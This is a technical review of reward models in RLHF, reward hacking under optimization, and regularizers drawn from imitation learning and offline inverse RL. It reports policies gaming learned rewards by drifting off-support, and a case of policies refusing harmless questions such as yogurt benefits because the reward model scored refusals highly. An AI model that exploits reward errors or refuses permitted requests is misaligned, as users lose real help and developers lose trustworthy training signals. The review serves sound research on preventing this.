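# Regularizing reward models outside their training data: from control tasks to language models

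## Reward models, their training data and reward hacking

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and a response and returns a number that estimates how good people would judge the response to be. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of responses, the reward model learns to predict their choices, and developers then train the language model to produce responses that score well. No group of annotators could read every response generated during training, so the reward model scores the responses instead. But the reward model has learned from a limited set of examples, while training pushes the language model toward whatever scores highest. That can include text unlike any of the examples, and the scores for such text may be badly wrong.

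Researchers in robotics and simulated control met the same problem when they learned reward functions from demonstrations and human judgments instead of writing them by hand. They added regularizers, which are extra training terms or constraints that shape a network beyond fitting its data. A regularizer might force the reward to vary smoothly or deduct reward for unfamiliar inputs. It is much less settled whether these methods keep a reward model for text reliable once a language model trains against it.

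### How a reward model learns from comparisons

Each training example is a prompt with two responses, one that the annotator chose and one that the annotator rejected. Lambert's textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes the usual way to build a reward model. The developer starts from a pretrained language model and takes the hidden state (the vector of numbers inside the network) at the last token (a word or piece of a word) of the response. A small linear layer turns that vector into a single score. The vector has 4,096 entries in LLaMA 7B, an open model, according to a survey by Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), also titled *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. The score is a weighted sum of those entries.

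The link between scores and choices comes from the Bradley-Terry model of paired comparisons, dating from 1952. It makes the probability of a preference depend only on the difference between two scores:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Training then minimizes the Bradley-Terry loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the annotator's actual choice:

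loss = −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected))

Suppose a prompt asks for the capital of Australia, and the annotator prefers a response that names Canberra to one that names Sydney. If the reward model scores them 1.5 and 0.5, the difference is 1, the predicted probability of the annotator's choice is 0.73, and the loss is 0.31. If the scores are reversed, the probability falls to 0.27, the loss rises to 1.31, and the next training step pushes the Canberra score up and the Sydney score down almost three times as strongly. A gap of 4 in favor of Canberra would reduce the loss to 0.02. Widening the gap always lowers the loss further, but no finite gap brings it to zero. This is partly why developers stop training early. Lambert reports that they most commonly make a single pass over the data, to avoid overfitting.

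Adding 100 to both scores doesn't change the result of this calculation. Comparisons determine the differences between responses' scores, but they don't directly constrain the score of a response that never appears in a pair. That score depends on how the network generalizes.

### How a policy trains against the score

The model that produces the responses is called the policy. The simplest way to use a reward model is best-of-n selection, which samples n responses to a prompt and keeps the one with the highest score, without changing the policy's weights. The usual measure of how far this moves the output from the original policy is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, the average log-ratio between the new and old probabilities of the responses that the new policy produces. For best-of-n, it equals log n − (n − 1)/n, so it grows slowly, from 1.8 at n = 16 to 5.9 at n = 1,000 and about 10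 at n = 60,000.

Reinforcement learning changes the weights, and can go much further. Because of that, RLHF commonly maximizes the reward minus a KL penalty:

average of r(x, y) − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here x is the prompt, y the response, π the policy in training, and π_ref a frozen reference model, typically the policy as it was before this stage. The coefficient β sets how strongly the policy is penalized for moving away from the reference. Liu and colleagues explain that without this penalty, the policy may drift far from the reference and exploit weaknesses in the reward model instead of improving. In the objective's exact solution, each response's probability is its reference probability multiplied by e^(r/β), rescaled so that the probabilities sum to one. Because the score r is divided by β in the exponent, a small β magnifies the effect of score differences on these probabilities.

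In practice nobody can compute that solution over all possible texts, so developers approach it by policy gradient. They sample responses, score them, and nudge the weights θ in the direction

∇J(θ) = average of (r(x, y) − b) · ∇ log π(y | x)

The factor ∇ log π(y | x) is the change in the weights that makes the sampled response more likely. It is multiplied by the advantage, which is the reward minus a baseline b. If four responses to one prompt score 2, 1, 1 and 0 and the baseline is their mean, their advantages are +1, 0, 0 and −1. The update raises the probability of the best response and lowers that of the worst, while the middle two contribute nothing to it. This plain form is REINFORCE. Lambert describes the two variants most used on language models. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) learns its baseline with a second network and removes the incentive to move a token's probability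 more than a set ratio in one round. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) drops the second network, uses the mean reward over a group of responses to the same prompt as its baseline, and divides by the group's standard deviation so that the overall scale of the scores cancels.

The KL penalty can be part of the reward, as in PPO, or a separate term in the loss, as in GRPO. Lambert adds that the penalty has become less common as developers have moved toward rewards that a program can check, such as whether a mathematical answer is correct, and that many reasoning setups switch it off.

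### Support, and why a good fit is not enough

The support of a reward model is the region of inputs that its training data cover. Anything outside it is off-support, or out-of-distribution. For a robot arm one can picture this as a cloud of positions and movements. For text the boundary takes more defining. Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization*, work token by token: they model the distribution of next tokens in the preference data, and count a response as supported only if every one of its tokens has a probability above zero given what came before. (A language model gives every token some probability, so in practice this needs a cutoff.)

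A reward model can do very well on its support and still be a poor target for optimization. Suppose the reference model's ordinary responses all score about 0, but one response in a million is nonsense that the reward model mistakenly scores at 10. A held-out test of 10,000 pairs has about a 2% chance of containing even one such response, so test accuracy would look the same with or without the flaw. The exact solution of the KL-penalized objective with β = 0.5 multiplies the nonsense's weight by e^20, about 485 million, so the nonsense makes up 99.8% of the optimized policy's output. Best-of-1,000 would return it for about one prompt in a thousand. Policy gradient falls somewhere between the two, because it must sample the nonsense before it can reinforce it, but each reinforcement makes sampling it again more likely.

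Real reward models lose accuracy on the responses that training produces. Dai and colleagues collected responses generated during RLHF, paired them with the initial model's responses to the same prompts, and compared the reward model's choices with those of a stronger reward model. On supported responses, its choices matched the stronger model's 75.91% of the time, about the same as its accuracy on its ordinary test set. On unsupported responses, the figure was 58.10%, where guessing would give 50%. Unsupported responses grew more frequent during training and became common late, after the policy had already been through many rounds of selection for high scores, so that selection could account for some of the drop.

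Earlier, Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024), in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, had distinguished prompt shift, where the questions differ from those in the training data, from response shift, where the questions stay the same but a different model answers them. Reward models lost accuracy under both. RLHF itself causes response shift, because every update changes the model that is answering.

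Reward model benchmarks capture only part of this. *RewardBench 2* (2025) compared benchmark scores with the quality of policies after PPO and found that the scores could identify weak reward models but little else, because reward models scoring from 49.8 to 68.5 produced similarly good policies. The policies were much worse when the reward model and the policy came from different base models, or when the reward model had trained on a different distribution of prompts. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) likewise interprets the wider literature as showing that high accuracy on familiar data does not guarantee a well-aligned policy.

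### Reward hacking and the gold-reward experiment

Reward hacking, or overoptimization, occurs when optimization keeps raising the learned reward while true quality stalls or falls. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) gave the first formal definition. It calls a proxy reward unhackable if raising it can never lower the true reward, and proves that over the full set of stochastic policies this holds only when one of the two rewards is constant. No regularizer can therefore make a useful reward model unhackable in that sense, so the realistic aim is a proxy that can be optimized further before it fails. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) offers a definition closer to that aim. Under this definition, a proxy is reasonable if it correlates with the true reward on the behavior of some base policy, and hacking has happened if optimizing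 the proxy leaves the true reward lower than the base policy's.

*Which Preferences to Train On?* (2026), a paper on training for several objectives at once, describes a recent case. When the weight on harmlessness was high, policies trained on prompts from HH-RLHF, a public dataset of helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons, refused questions such as "What are some of the health benefits of yogurt?" The reward model used in training gave these refusals high scores, but a second reward model, not used in training the policies, gave them low scores. The problem did not arise on a dataset of truly harmful prompts, where refusing is correct. The refusals may not have been outside the reward model's training distribution, since polite refusals must be among the most common texts in any harmlessness dataset.

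Measuring reward hacking requires knowing true quality, but human judgments are too expensive to collect at every step of every run. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, avoided this problem with a design that most later tests have copied. They used a reward model with 6 billion parameters, the "gold" reward, as a stand-in for true quality. It labeled 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the one with the higher gold score as preferred. They held back a tenth of the pairs for validation and trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on the rest. Then they optimized a policy against each proxy, with best-of-n and with PPO (mostly with no KL penalty), and tracked the gold score.

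It rose and then fell, while the proxy score went on climbing. With d for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, the gold score followed

best-of-n: d(α − βd)  
reinforcement learning: d(α − β log d)

where α and β are fitted constants (this β has nothing to do with the penalty coefficient above). Under the best-of-n formula quality peaks at d = α/2β and is back where it started at twice that distance. Gao and colleagues chose that formula from data up to n = 1,000 and then tested it up to n = 60,000, so it counts as a prediction and not only a fit. Larger proxies and more comparisons both helped, though with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the proxies barely beat chance.

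If the proxy were the gold reward plus independent, well-behaved noise, selecting on it would partly select for noise, but the gold score would still rise with the proxy score. With equal variances, half of each point gained would be real. Some other cause is needed to explain why the gold score falls, and Gao and colleagues expected the main one to be the policy leaving the proxy's training distribution. For example, if longer answers are always better in the data, the proxy learns that longer is better without limit. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) gives the same account, in which strong optimization drives the policy into regions where the evaluator had little data. However, the gold-reward experiment did not test this explanation separately.

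The gold reward is also a model, so this design cannot detect any mistake it shares with the proxy, or any gap between what annotators choose and what people want. Gao and colleagues acknowledged this limitation.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the design at a more current scale, with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, up to 300,000 comparisons and best-of-n up to 8,192. The best achievable gain in gold reward grew roughly with √log M, where M is the number of comparisons, so going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises √log M by only about 40%. They also proved an upper bound of the same form that holds however one fits the proxy. The proof assumes that the quality of each response is independent of every other, so a comparison between two responses carries no information about a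 third. Methods that smooth a reward model rely on similar responses deserving similar scores, so the bound may not limit them.

### Four methods and the question of transfer

Four kinds of method try to limit the damage off-support.

- Smoothness penalties punish a reward function for changing steeply between nearby inputs, most often through a gradient penalty on its slope, a device that imitation learning made standard.
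- Hidden-state regularization adds a training term that keeps the vector behind the score informative in general, for instance by requiring it to go on predicting text, so that fitting a modest set of comparisons does not distort it.
- Adversarial negatives are responses that someone has generated to score high while being bad, and the reward model then trains on them as the rejected member of a pair.
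- Out-of-distribution penalties deduct from the reward in proportion to the reward model's uncertainty, or to the response's distance from the training data.

There is some reason to expect methods that work in control tasks to work for language models too. Laidlaw and colleagues found that in traffic control, pandemic response, blood glucose regulation and RLHF, the proxy reward correlates with the true reward on ordinary behavior, but the correlation breaks down when the proxy is optimized. In the traffic simulator, the proxy was average speed and the true reward was total commute time. The same methods may not fix the problem in every setting, however, and language differs from control in at least three ways that could affect how well they work.

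A robot's joint can turn by a hundredth of a degree, so it makes sense to ask how much the reward changes over a tiny step. Text is discrete, so the smallest possible edit to a response replaces, adds or removes a whole token, and a single token such as "not" can reverse the meaning. The network turns each token into a vector, and the reward does have a slope with respect to those vectors, but most points between two token vectors don't correspond to any text that a policy could write.

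Control tasks and language models also differ in how the policy is optimized. Several widely used control algorithms improve the policy by differentiating a learned value function with respect to the action, so sharp changes in a learned reward can affect the update. The policy-gradient formula for language models uses the reward's value at the sampled responses but not its slope, so a smoother reward can help only by changing which responses score above the baseline, or by how much.

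Reward models also differ in how often they get new data. In adversarial imitation learning, the area of reward learning where gradient penalties have the longest record, the reward network trains alongside the policy and keeps receiving data on its latest behavior. A language model usually trains against a frozen reward model. *Rufus-Air* (2026), an open post-training recipe, is typical in that its last stage ran on 75,815 prompts against a ready-made reward model, with a deduction for length. Some developers collect fresh comparisons and retrain the reward model between rounds. Gao and colleagues calculated that, if their fitted constants stay the same from round to round, splitting a run into k rounds with a new reward model for each adds β · d · log k to the final gold score, where d is the distance the policy travels. The benefit therefore grows with that distance. A regularizer for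 a frozen reward model has to work over the whole distance, without new data to correct errors along the way.

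## What regularized rewards achieved in control tasks

Most of the evidence for smoothing a learned reward comes from imitation learning, in which a policy learns from recordings of an expert instead of a hand-written reward function. The expert may be a person or, more often in experiments, another policy that does the task well. The simplest method trains the policy to copy the expert's action in each recorded state. But small mistakes lead the policy into states that the recordings don't cover, where it has no action to copy, and the mistakes build up. Adversarial imitation learning instead learns a reward from the recordings and trains the policy on that reward as it practices the task.

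### A reward that trains alongside the policy

The method trains two networks against each other. The policy acts in the environment. A classifier, the discriminator, takes a state s (such as joint angles and velocities) and an action a (such as the force at each joint) and outputs D(s, a), its estimate of the probability that the pair came from the expert. It minimizes the usual classification loss:

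loss = −average of log D(s, a) over expert pairs − average of log(1 − D(s, a)) over policy pairs

The policy's reward is r(s, a) = −log(1 − D(s, a)), which rises as its behavior more closely resembles the expert's. A pair with D = 0.1 gets a reward of 0.11, one with D = 0.5 gets 0.69, and one with D = 0.9 gets 2.30. Training alternates between the two networks, adding the policy's latest behavior to the discriminator's data as negative examples. If the policy finds an odd movement that the discriminator misclassifies as the expert's, that movement soon appears in the data with a negative label and its reward falls. Ideally, the policy matches the expert and the discriminator can do no better than output 0.5 everywhere.

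The original version trains on-policy, meaning that each update uses only behavior that the current policy has just produced. Blondé, Strasser and Kalousis (2020), in *Lipschitzness Is All You Need to Tame Off-Policy Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, studied a later, off-policy version, which stores past behavior and reuses it. Off-policy versions had cut the amount of practice by a factor of up to 100. They rely on a critic, a network Q(s, a) that estimates the total future reward after taking action a in state s. The critic learns by bootstrapping, which means that its training target includes its own estimate for the next step:

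target = r(s, a) + γ · Q(s′, a′)

The discount factor γ is slightly below 1. The policy shifts each action in the direction that increases Q fastest, so the slope of Q is the training signal.

Blondé and colleagues used 10 demonstrations per task and kept every twentieth step, which left about 500 expert pairs. A neural network can memorize that many, scoring them near 1 and everything else near 0, so the reward has a spike at each expert pair. The critic then learns the same spikes, its bad estimates feed back into its own targets, and the policy overfits to a nearby spike.

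### Two ways to limit the slope

The gradient penalty adds a term to the discriminator's loss:

λ · average of (‖∇D(s, a)‖ − k)²

Here ‖∇D(s, a)‖ is the steepness of D with respect to the state and action, k is a target steepness, usually 1, and λ is a weight. With λ = 10, a point with slope 3 adds 40 to the average, while a point with slope 1.1 adds only 0.1. The formula also penalizes slopes below k. Blondé and colleagues tried a one-sided version that penalizes only slopes above k, and it worked about equally well.

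Spectral normalization changes the weights themselves. It divides each layer's weight matrix W by its largest singular value σ(W), the most that the matrix can stretch any vector:

W_normalized = W / σ(W)

After this division, no matrix can enlarge the difference between two inputs. If the activation functions don't enlarge it either, the whole network has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1. This limit holds for all inputs, including those outside the training data, while a gradient penalty acts only at sampled points.

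Both devices smooth the discriminator D, but the reward is a function of D and has its own slope, ‖∇D‖/(1 − D). When D is close to 0, as it is for a beginner's behavior, the reward is about as smooth as D. At D = 0.5 the reward is twice as steep as D, and as D approaches 1 its slope is no longer bounded. The alternative reward, log D, has a slope of ‖∇D‖/D, which can explode early in training, when D is close to 0. Blondé and colleagues proposed this as the reason log D did badly in their tests.

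### Training with and without the penalty

The off-policy tests used five simulated robots, from a double pendulum with one action dimension to a four-legged "ant" with 111 state dimensions and eight action dimensions. Each configuration ran with five random seeds for 12 or 48 hours. The measure of success was the environment's own reward, which the policies never received in training.

Without a gradient penalty, the policies collected almost no reward. Spectral normalization helped slightly. Adding label smoothing, which replaces the expert label of 1 with a random number between 0.7 and 1.2, helped much more but still left the results far below the expert's. With the gradient penalty, the policies came close to the expert, and adding label smoothing made little difference. The gap between policies trained with and without the penalty was small only on the pendulum, the easiest task.

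In on-policy training, by contrast, the policies reached peak performance without the penalty. The penalty slowed learning on two of the five robots and sped it up on the other three, most visibly on a humanoid with 376 state dimensions. Blondé and colleagues took this as support for their view that bootstrapping makes a smooth reward necessary. That reading is reasonable, but the off-policy version also draws its negatives from a mixture of old policies and improves the policy by following the critic's gradient, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of bootstrapping.

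Smoothing the critic did not remove the need for a smooth reward. Every run, including the failed ones, added a little noise to the actions in the critic's targets. Blondé and colleagues showed that for small noise this is roughly equivalent to a gradient penalty on Q with respect to the action.

These failures don't look much like reward hacking, because the policy mostly failed to learn, rather than improving and then getting worse. So the ablation is good evidence that a smooth reward is easier to optimize, but only indirect evidence that it is harder to exploit.

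One of the comparison methods, random expert distillation, is closer to the language model setting because it learns a reward from the expert's data beforehand and then freezes it. The frozen reward is higher for actions that resemble those data. On every robot, the policy learned to survive until the time limit and then stopped improving, because once it behaved roughly like the expert, all its actions earned nearly the same reward. Blondé and colleagues didn't try a gradient penalty on this frozen reward. It probably wouldn't have fixed the problem, since the reward was already too flat where the policy ended up.

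### How variation compounds through a value function

The theory behind the result is about how a small change in the current state spreads into the future. Assume that the environment and the policy are both deterministic. Let δ be the Lipschitz constant of the reward, A the most that the next state can change per unit of change in the current state and action, and B the most that the policy's action can change per unit of change in the state. A unit change now can alter the next state-action pair by at most

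c = A · √(1 + B²)

and the pair after that by at most c², and so on. The reward k steps ahead can therefore change by at most δ · c^k, which the critic discounts by γ^k. Adding up all the steps gives

slope of Q ≤ δ · (1 + γc + γ²c² + …) = δ / (1 − γc), provided that γc is below 1

Blondé and colleagues printed a smaller bound, δ/√(1 − γ²C) with C = A² · max(1, B²). It is wrong because its proof assumes that the squared length of a sum of vectors is never more than the sum of their squared lengths, which is false when the vectors point the same way. For example, if the state never changes and the reward equals the state, raising the state by 1 raises every future reward by 1, and with γ = 0.99 the value rises by 100. The printed bound on this rise is only 7.1, while the sum above gives exactly 100.

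The main idea still holds after the correction, and the effect is larger than the paper claims. With γ = 0.99 and δ = 1, the upper bound on the value's slope is about 9 when c = 0.9 and 100 when c = 1. When c = 1.02, the infinite sum diverges, and the bound over an episode of 1,000 steps is about 1.75 million. Making the reward smoother lowers these bounds in proportion to δ. But at c = 1.02 the bound grows exponentially with the number of steps, so making the reward ten times smoother offsets only about 236 steps of growth. The argument also requires a critic that adds up rewards over many steps, which GRPO does not have.

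### Where the penalty acted

Blondé and colleagues compared three places to sample the gradient penalty: on straight lines between expert pairs and policy pairs, in a cloud of noise around the expert pairs, and in a similar cloud around the policy pairs. Sampling on the lines gave the best and steadiest results on every robot except the pendulum. The two clouds performed alike, which isn't surprising because their noise had a variance of 10 while the observations ranged only from −5 to 5, so they covered much the same region.

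The lines are useful because they follow the policy. As its behavior approaches the expert's, they get shorter, and the penalty concentrates on the region where the policy is heading. To check whether the reward was smooth there, Blondé and colleagues computed a score at the policy's own actions. The score equals 1 where the discriminator's slope is within the target and falls toward 0 where the slope is steeper. It was close to 1 with the lines, between 0.1 and 0.7 with the clouds, and close to 0 without a penalty. Across these placements and values of λ from 0.001 to 10, higher scores went with higher returns.

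This is a correlation among runs that differ in penalty strength, so it can't show that smoothness itself caused the result. It does show that a penalty can leave the reward steep in the places that the policy visits. Penalizing only the training responses might have the same effect on a frozen reward model.

### A larger study found that other regularizers do as well

All of this came from a single set of hyperparameters, the settings a developer chooses before training. In *What Matters for Adversarial Imitation Learning?*, Orsini, Raichuk and colleagues (2021) trained more than 500,000 agents to find out which choices still work well when the other choices also vary. In their main sweep, they picked random values for 43 settings for each of more than 250,000 agents.

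The study used ten tasks. Five were walking robots, including the humanoid. The other five used a simulated five-fingered hand that turns a pen, opens a door or hammers a nail. The door and hammer tasks each appeared twice, once with demonstrations from a trained policy and once with demonstrations from people. Each task came with 11 demonstrations. To compare regularizers, the study took the 95th percentile of scores among agents that used each one, which approximates the score a developer could expect from the best of about 13 random configurations.

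Spectral normalization did best overall. The gradient penalty was slightly behind, level with two regularizers that are not specific to adversarial training, dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, and weight decay, which shrinks the network's weights. In a later version of their own paper, Blondé and colleagues summarize the study and add mixup, which trains on blends of examples, to the regularizers that could match methods that explicitly encourage smoothness. The best-performing settings regularized heavily, with dropout removing 50% of the inputs and 75% of the hidden units.

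Regularization hardly mattered on the four easiest walking robots. Orsini and colleagues got excellent results on them with no explicit regularizer, although Blondé and colleagues had found the gradient penalty necessary on the same four robots and a pendulum. The difference seems to be partly due to the discriminator's learning rate. Without a regularizer, the best rate was 0.000001, which is 100 to 300 times lower than the best rate for the policy's algorithm. A discriminator that learns so slowly has little chance to develop spikes before the policy changes.

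The claim that a Lipschitz constraint is necessary doesn't hold beyond the original setup. Blondé and colleagues replied that dropout and weight decay also limit a network's Lipschitz constant, only less directly. That may well be true, but it makes the smoothness theory hard to distinguish from the simpler theory that a discriminator shouldn't overfit. Measuring the slopes of discriminators trained with dropout, or with a very low learning rate, would help distinguish the two. Later evidence also undermines the explanation for the failure of log D. Orsini and colleagues found that log D did only marginally worse than the best reward on synthetic demonstrations once they marked the ends of episodes explicitly, as Blondé and colleagues had done.

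Regularization was still important on hard tasks in the larger study. It helped on the humanoid and hand tasks, and it helped more with human demonstrations than with synthetic ones for the same tasks. Orsini and colleagues suspected that human quirks are easier to overfit. The best regularizer for the tasks with human demonstrations was a loss that treats the policy's behavior as unlabeled instead of negative, which had failed on every robot in the earlier paper. The study had only two such tasks, but the disagreement is a reason not to assume that a ranking of regularizers will carry over from one kind of data to another, let alone from robots to text.

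### Learning a conservative reward from fixed data

In adversarial imitation, the policy can act in the environment while the reward model is still training. Offline inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward from a fixed dataset, with no new interaction. The offline setting is closer to that of a frozen reward model for text.

Yue, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *CLARE*, tackled off-support errors by building conservatism into the reward. Their method starts with a small set of expert data and, usually, some lower-quality data. From all of it they train a dynamics model, an ensemble of networks that predict the next state from the current state and action. The policy then practices inside this simulation while the reward keeps updating. For the weights that they use in practice, the reward's loss is

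loss = average of r over the policy's simulated behavior − average of r over expert data − average of β(s, a) · r(s, a) over all data + a penalty on r²

Minimizing the loss lowers the reward for whatever the policy does in simulation and raises it for the data. The discriminator does something similar, but without the weight β, which depends on how uncertain the dynamics model is about each recorded pair. If the uncertainty exceeds a threshold u, β cancels the pair's contribution as expert data. The method then spreads the canceled weight evenly over all pairs below the threshold, expert or not.

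Suppose the dataset has 5,000 expert pairs and 5,000 random ones, and the model is confident about 4,000 of the expert pairs and 2,000 of the random ones. The other 1,000 expert pairs lose all their weight. Each of the 6,000 pairs the model is confident about gains a sixth of a normal expert pair's weight, so the expert pairs among them count 7/6 each and the random pairs 1/6. The policy gets the most reward by staying where the expert went and where the simulation is reliable.

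Yue and colleagues derived the weights from a bound on how far the learned policy's return can fall short of the expert's. One term of the bound is the dynamics model's average error multiplied by 2γ/(1 − γ), which is 198 when γ = 0.99. An average error of 1% therefore allows a shortfall of 1.98, when the largest possible shortfall is 2. The bound is useful for deciding which data to trust, but it guarantees almost nothing about a realistic policy.

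The measured results are much better than that. On four simulated robots, each with three mixtures of 10,000 recorded pairs, CLARE had the highest score of six methods in 11 of 12 settings. Its lead was largest when half the data were random. With that mixture on the Walker2d robot, it scored 2,874 and the next best method scored 257. The exception was the Hopper robot with expert data only, where IQ-Learn scored 2,854 and CLARE scored 2,605. With so little data, CLARE could still fall far below the expert's score. On Half-Cheetah with expert data only, it scored 4,975 and the expert scored 10,749.

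For comparison, Yue and colleagues also built a baseline that combined an ordinary learned reward with a policy optimizer that was conservative about unfamiliar actions. It scored near or below zero in almost every setting and never above 114. In that test, at least, a conservative optimizer didn't make up for a reward that was wrong outside its training data. But CLARE's policy training also includes a KL term that keeps the policy close to the recorded behavior, so CLARE's scores can't be attributed to the conservative reward alone.

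Park (2025), in *BiCQL-ML*, put the conservatism in the value function and let the reward follow from it. The critic's loss contains the term

α · (average of log Σ_a exp Q(s, a) − average of Q(s, a) over recorded actions)

which pushes down high values in general and pushes the values of recorded actions back up. The method then fits the reward to the difference between the critic's value for an action and the discounted value of the state that follows. Park tested the result by freezing the reward and training a new policy against it, which is the nearest thing in this group to the way a language model trains. With one demonstration, the method came out ahead of three alternatives on three of four robots. The paper presents its results only as learning curves, though, and its reference list credits *CLARE* to different authors under a different title. It deserves less weight than the other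 work here.

### Smoothness where states have a natural distance

More recently, *Enhancing VLM Reward Models Through Structure-Aware Fine-Tuning* (Koussios, Li and colleagues, 2026) applied a smoothness term to a reward model built from a large pretrained vision-language model, which turns images and text into vectors in a shared space. The reward is the similarity between the vector for the current camera image and the vector for a written description of the goal. Such rewards are noisy, and two nearly identical images can get quite different scores.

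Their Reward Lipschitz Regularization takes a short window of consecutive states and compares every pair in it:

loss = sum over pairs of (|r_i − r_j| / (‖s_i − s_j‖ + ε) − 1)²

Each reward and state is first divided by its average over the window, with a small number ε to prevent division by zero. If the state changes by a tenth of its average, the reward should change by about a tenth of its average. This is stricter than a Lipschitz limit because it also penalizes rewards that change too little.

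The Lipschitz term makes sense only where the distance between two states is meaningful. Koussios and colleagues used it for two classic small tasks, balancing a pole on a cart and driving a weak car up a hill. For two robot tasks, they judged it unsuitable and used a different loss, which requires equal rewards for images that should count as equivalent. On the car task, where only the Lipschitz term applied, it reduced a standard measure of the distance between the learned and true rewards from 0.311 to 0.233. A rival approach needed about 670 preference comparisons to train an equally good policy.

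The car task suits the method unusually well because the true reward is mostly the car's horizontal position, so a reward that changes in proportion to the state is already nearly right. Koussios and colleagues had also pretrained the model on the true reward until it could partly solve the task. Their fine-tuning couldn't make up for a starting model that had learned nothing about a task. Still, the policies were trained with PPO, so a smoother reward can help under policy gradient, at least when the smoothing matches the task.

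*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting* (2026) is also framed around human feedback, but it reports results on control and discrete decision tasks. It therefore adds to the evidence from control tasks but doesn't test a reward model for text.

### Conditions behind the results

The methods worked in settings that supplied several things a language model's training may lack.

| Work | Continuous inputs | Bootstrapped values | Reward updated against the policy | Learned dynamics model |
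| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Blondé and colleagues | Yes | Yes, where the penalty was essential | Yes | No |
| Orsini and colleagues | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Yue and colleagues | Yes | Yes | Yes, in simulation | Yes |
| Park | Yes | Yes | No, frozen before the final policy trains | No |
| Koussios and colleagues | Yes, for the distances between states | Partly, through PPO's value network | Yes, after each batch of experience | No |

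Gradient penalties need continuous inputs, which text provides only inside the network. Bootstrapping matters most to the argument for these penalties, because they were clearly necessary in only one case, and that need disappeared when Blondé and colleagues trained on-policy. A reward model that is updated against the policy can also correct its own mistakes, so it is difficult to say how much the regularizer contributed to the success.

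The dynamics model is the hardest of these conditions to carry over to language models. CLARE relies less on data where its dynamics model is unreliable, but a language model's environment only appends the chosen token to the text, which is easy to simulate perfectly. With no dynamics error, every β would be zero and CLARE would reduce to ordinary inverse reinforcement learning. A version for text would need another source of uncertainty, most likely the reward model itself.

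## The case for regularizing a reward model's hidden states

Most reward networks in the control experiments started from random weights and learned only from the task's own data. A reward model for text starts from a language model already trained on a large amount of text. Some researchers think this base model's hidden states already contain features that would separate good responses from bad ones in situations the comparisons never cover, and that preference training causes off-support errors by distorting those features. The remedy would be to protect the features while the model learns to score. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) gives a similar diagnosis, in which reward models overfit and then can't handle the changing responses that reinforcement learning produces.

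### How fine-tuning can distort features

A reward model's head, the layer that produces the score, starts with random weights, so its first scores are meaningless. Training updates the head and the rest of the network together, so the early updates partly fit the network to a head that is still close to random.

*Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (2022) supplied the theory, with a proof for a two-layer linear network. In that network, training changes features only for inputs that overlap with the training data, but any change to the head affects the output for every input. Suppose the base model represents factual errors in recipes and in medical advice the same way, but all the training comparisons are about recipes. Fine-tuning can shift the representation of recipe errors and adjust the head to match. Medical errors keep their old representation,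 so the adjusted head scores them wrongly.

Training only the head avoids the mismatch, but the features can't adapt to the task. Training the head first and the whole network afterwards gave better accuracy on both familiar and unfamiliar data. The experiments were in computer vision, and transformers are not two-layer linear networks. This work is therefore a reason to look for distortion in reward models, but it can't be used to estimate how large that distortion is.

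### Two heads on the same hidden states

The best-known attempt to prevent the distortion is the Generalizable Reward Model (GRM), from Yang, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *Regularizing Hidden States Enables Learning Generalizable Reward Model for LLMs*. An ordinary reward model discards the base model's language head, the layer that turns hidden states into next-token probabilities. GRM keeps it and adds a reward head beside it. For each comparison, the network computes one set of hidden states. The reward head uses them to score the two responses, and the language head uses them to predict the text of the chosen response. Both errors then adjust the shared network:

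loss = (1 − α) · Bradley-Terry loss + α · text loss

text loss = −log σ(β · log π_LM(chosen response | prompt))

Here π_LM is the probability from the language head, β is 0.1, and α is 0.01 (or 0.001 if the reward head is a single linear layer). For a chosen response of 100 tokens with an average log-probability of −1 each, the total log-probability is −100, the text loss is about 10, and its weighted contribution at α = 0.01 is 0.10. A reward model that has learned nothing has a Bradley-Terry loss of 0.69, so the text loss is a modest but not negligible part of the total.

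At values like these, the text loss is almost exactly −β · log π_LM, which is β times the usual loss for supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which a model learns to reproduce given responses. The effective weight on the SFT loss is α · β, or 0.001. Yang and colleagues got similar results when they used the SFT loss directly with a weight of 0.001.

They also tried two text losses based on direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a language model on comparisons using its own log-probabilities as scores. With 400,000 comparisons, all three versions did about equally well. With 40,000, SFT did best. SFT also took the least compute.

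### The derivation and where it stops

Yang and colleagues didn't arrive at the text loss only by thinking about features. They started from a reward model that trains against an adversary, a policy that is free to seek out its highest scores:

minimize over r: Bradley-Terry loss + γ · max over π of [average r under π − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)]

The reward must fit the comparisons while leaving an adversarial policy as little as possible to gain. The best adversary is the exact solution of the KL-penalized objective, π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · e^(r/β) / Z(x), where dividing by Z(x) makes the probabilities sum to one. The objective's maximum is then β · log Z(x), averaged over prompts, which is a soft maximum of the reward over everything the reference model could write.

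Adding a constant to every reward would raise this term without changing any comparison, so the derivation needs a zero point. Yang and colleagues put it at the average reward of the chosen responses. For a single comparison, the penalty is then

β · log Z(x) − r(x, chosen) = −β · log [π*(chosen | x) / π_ref(chosen | x)]

Because π_ref is fixed, minimizing the right-hand side is equivalent to minimizing the SFT loss, which raises the probability of the chosen response under π*. Rewriting part of the Bradley-Terry loss in terms of π* gives the DPO loss, because Z(x) cancels when one reward is subtracted from the other.

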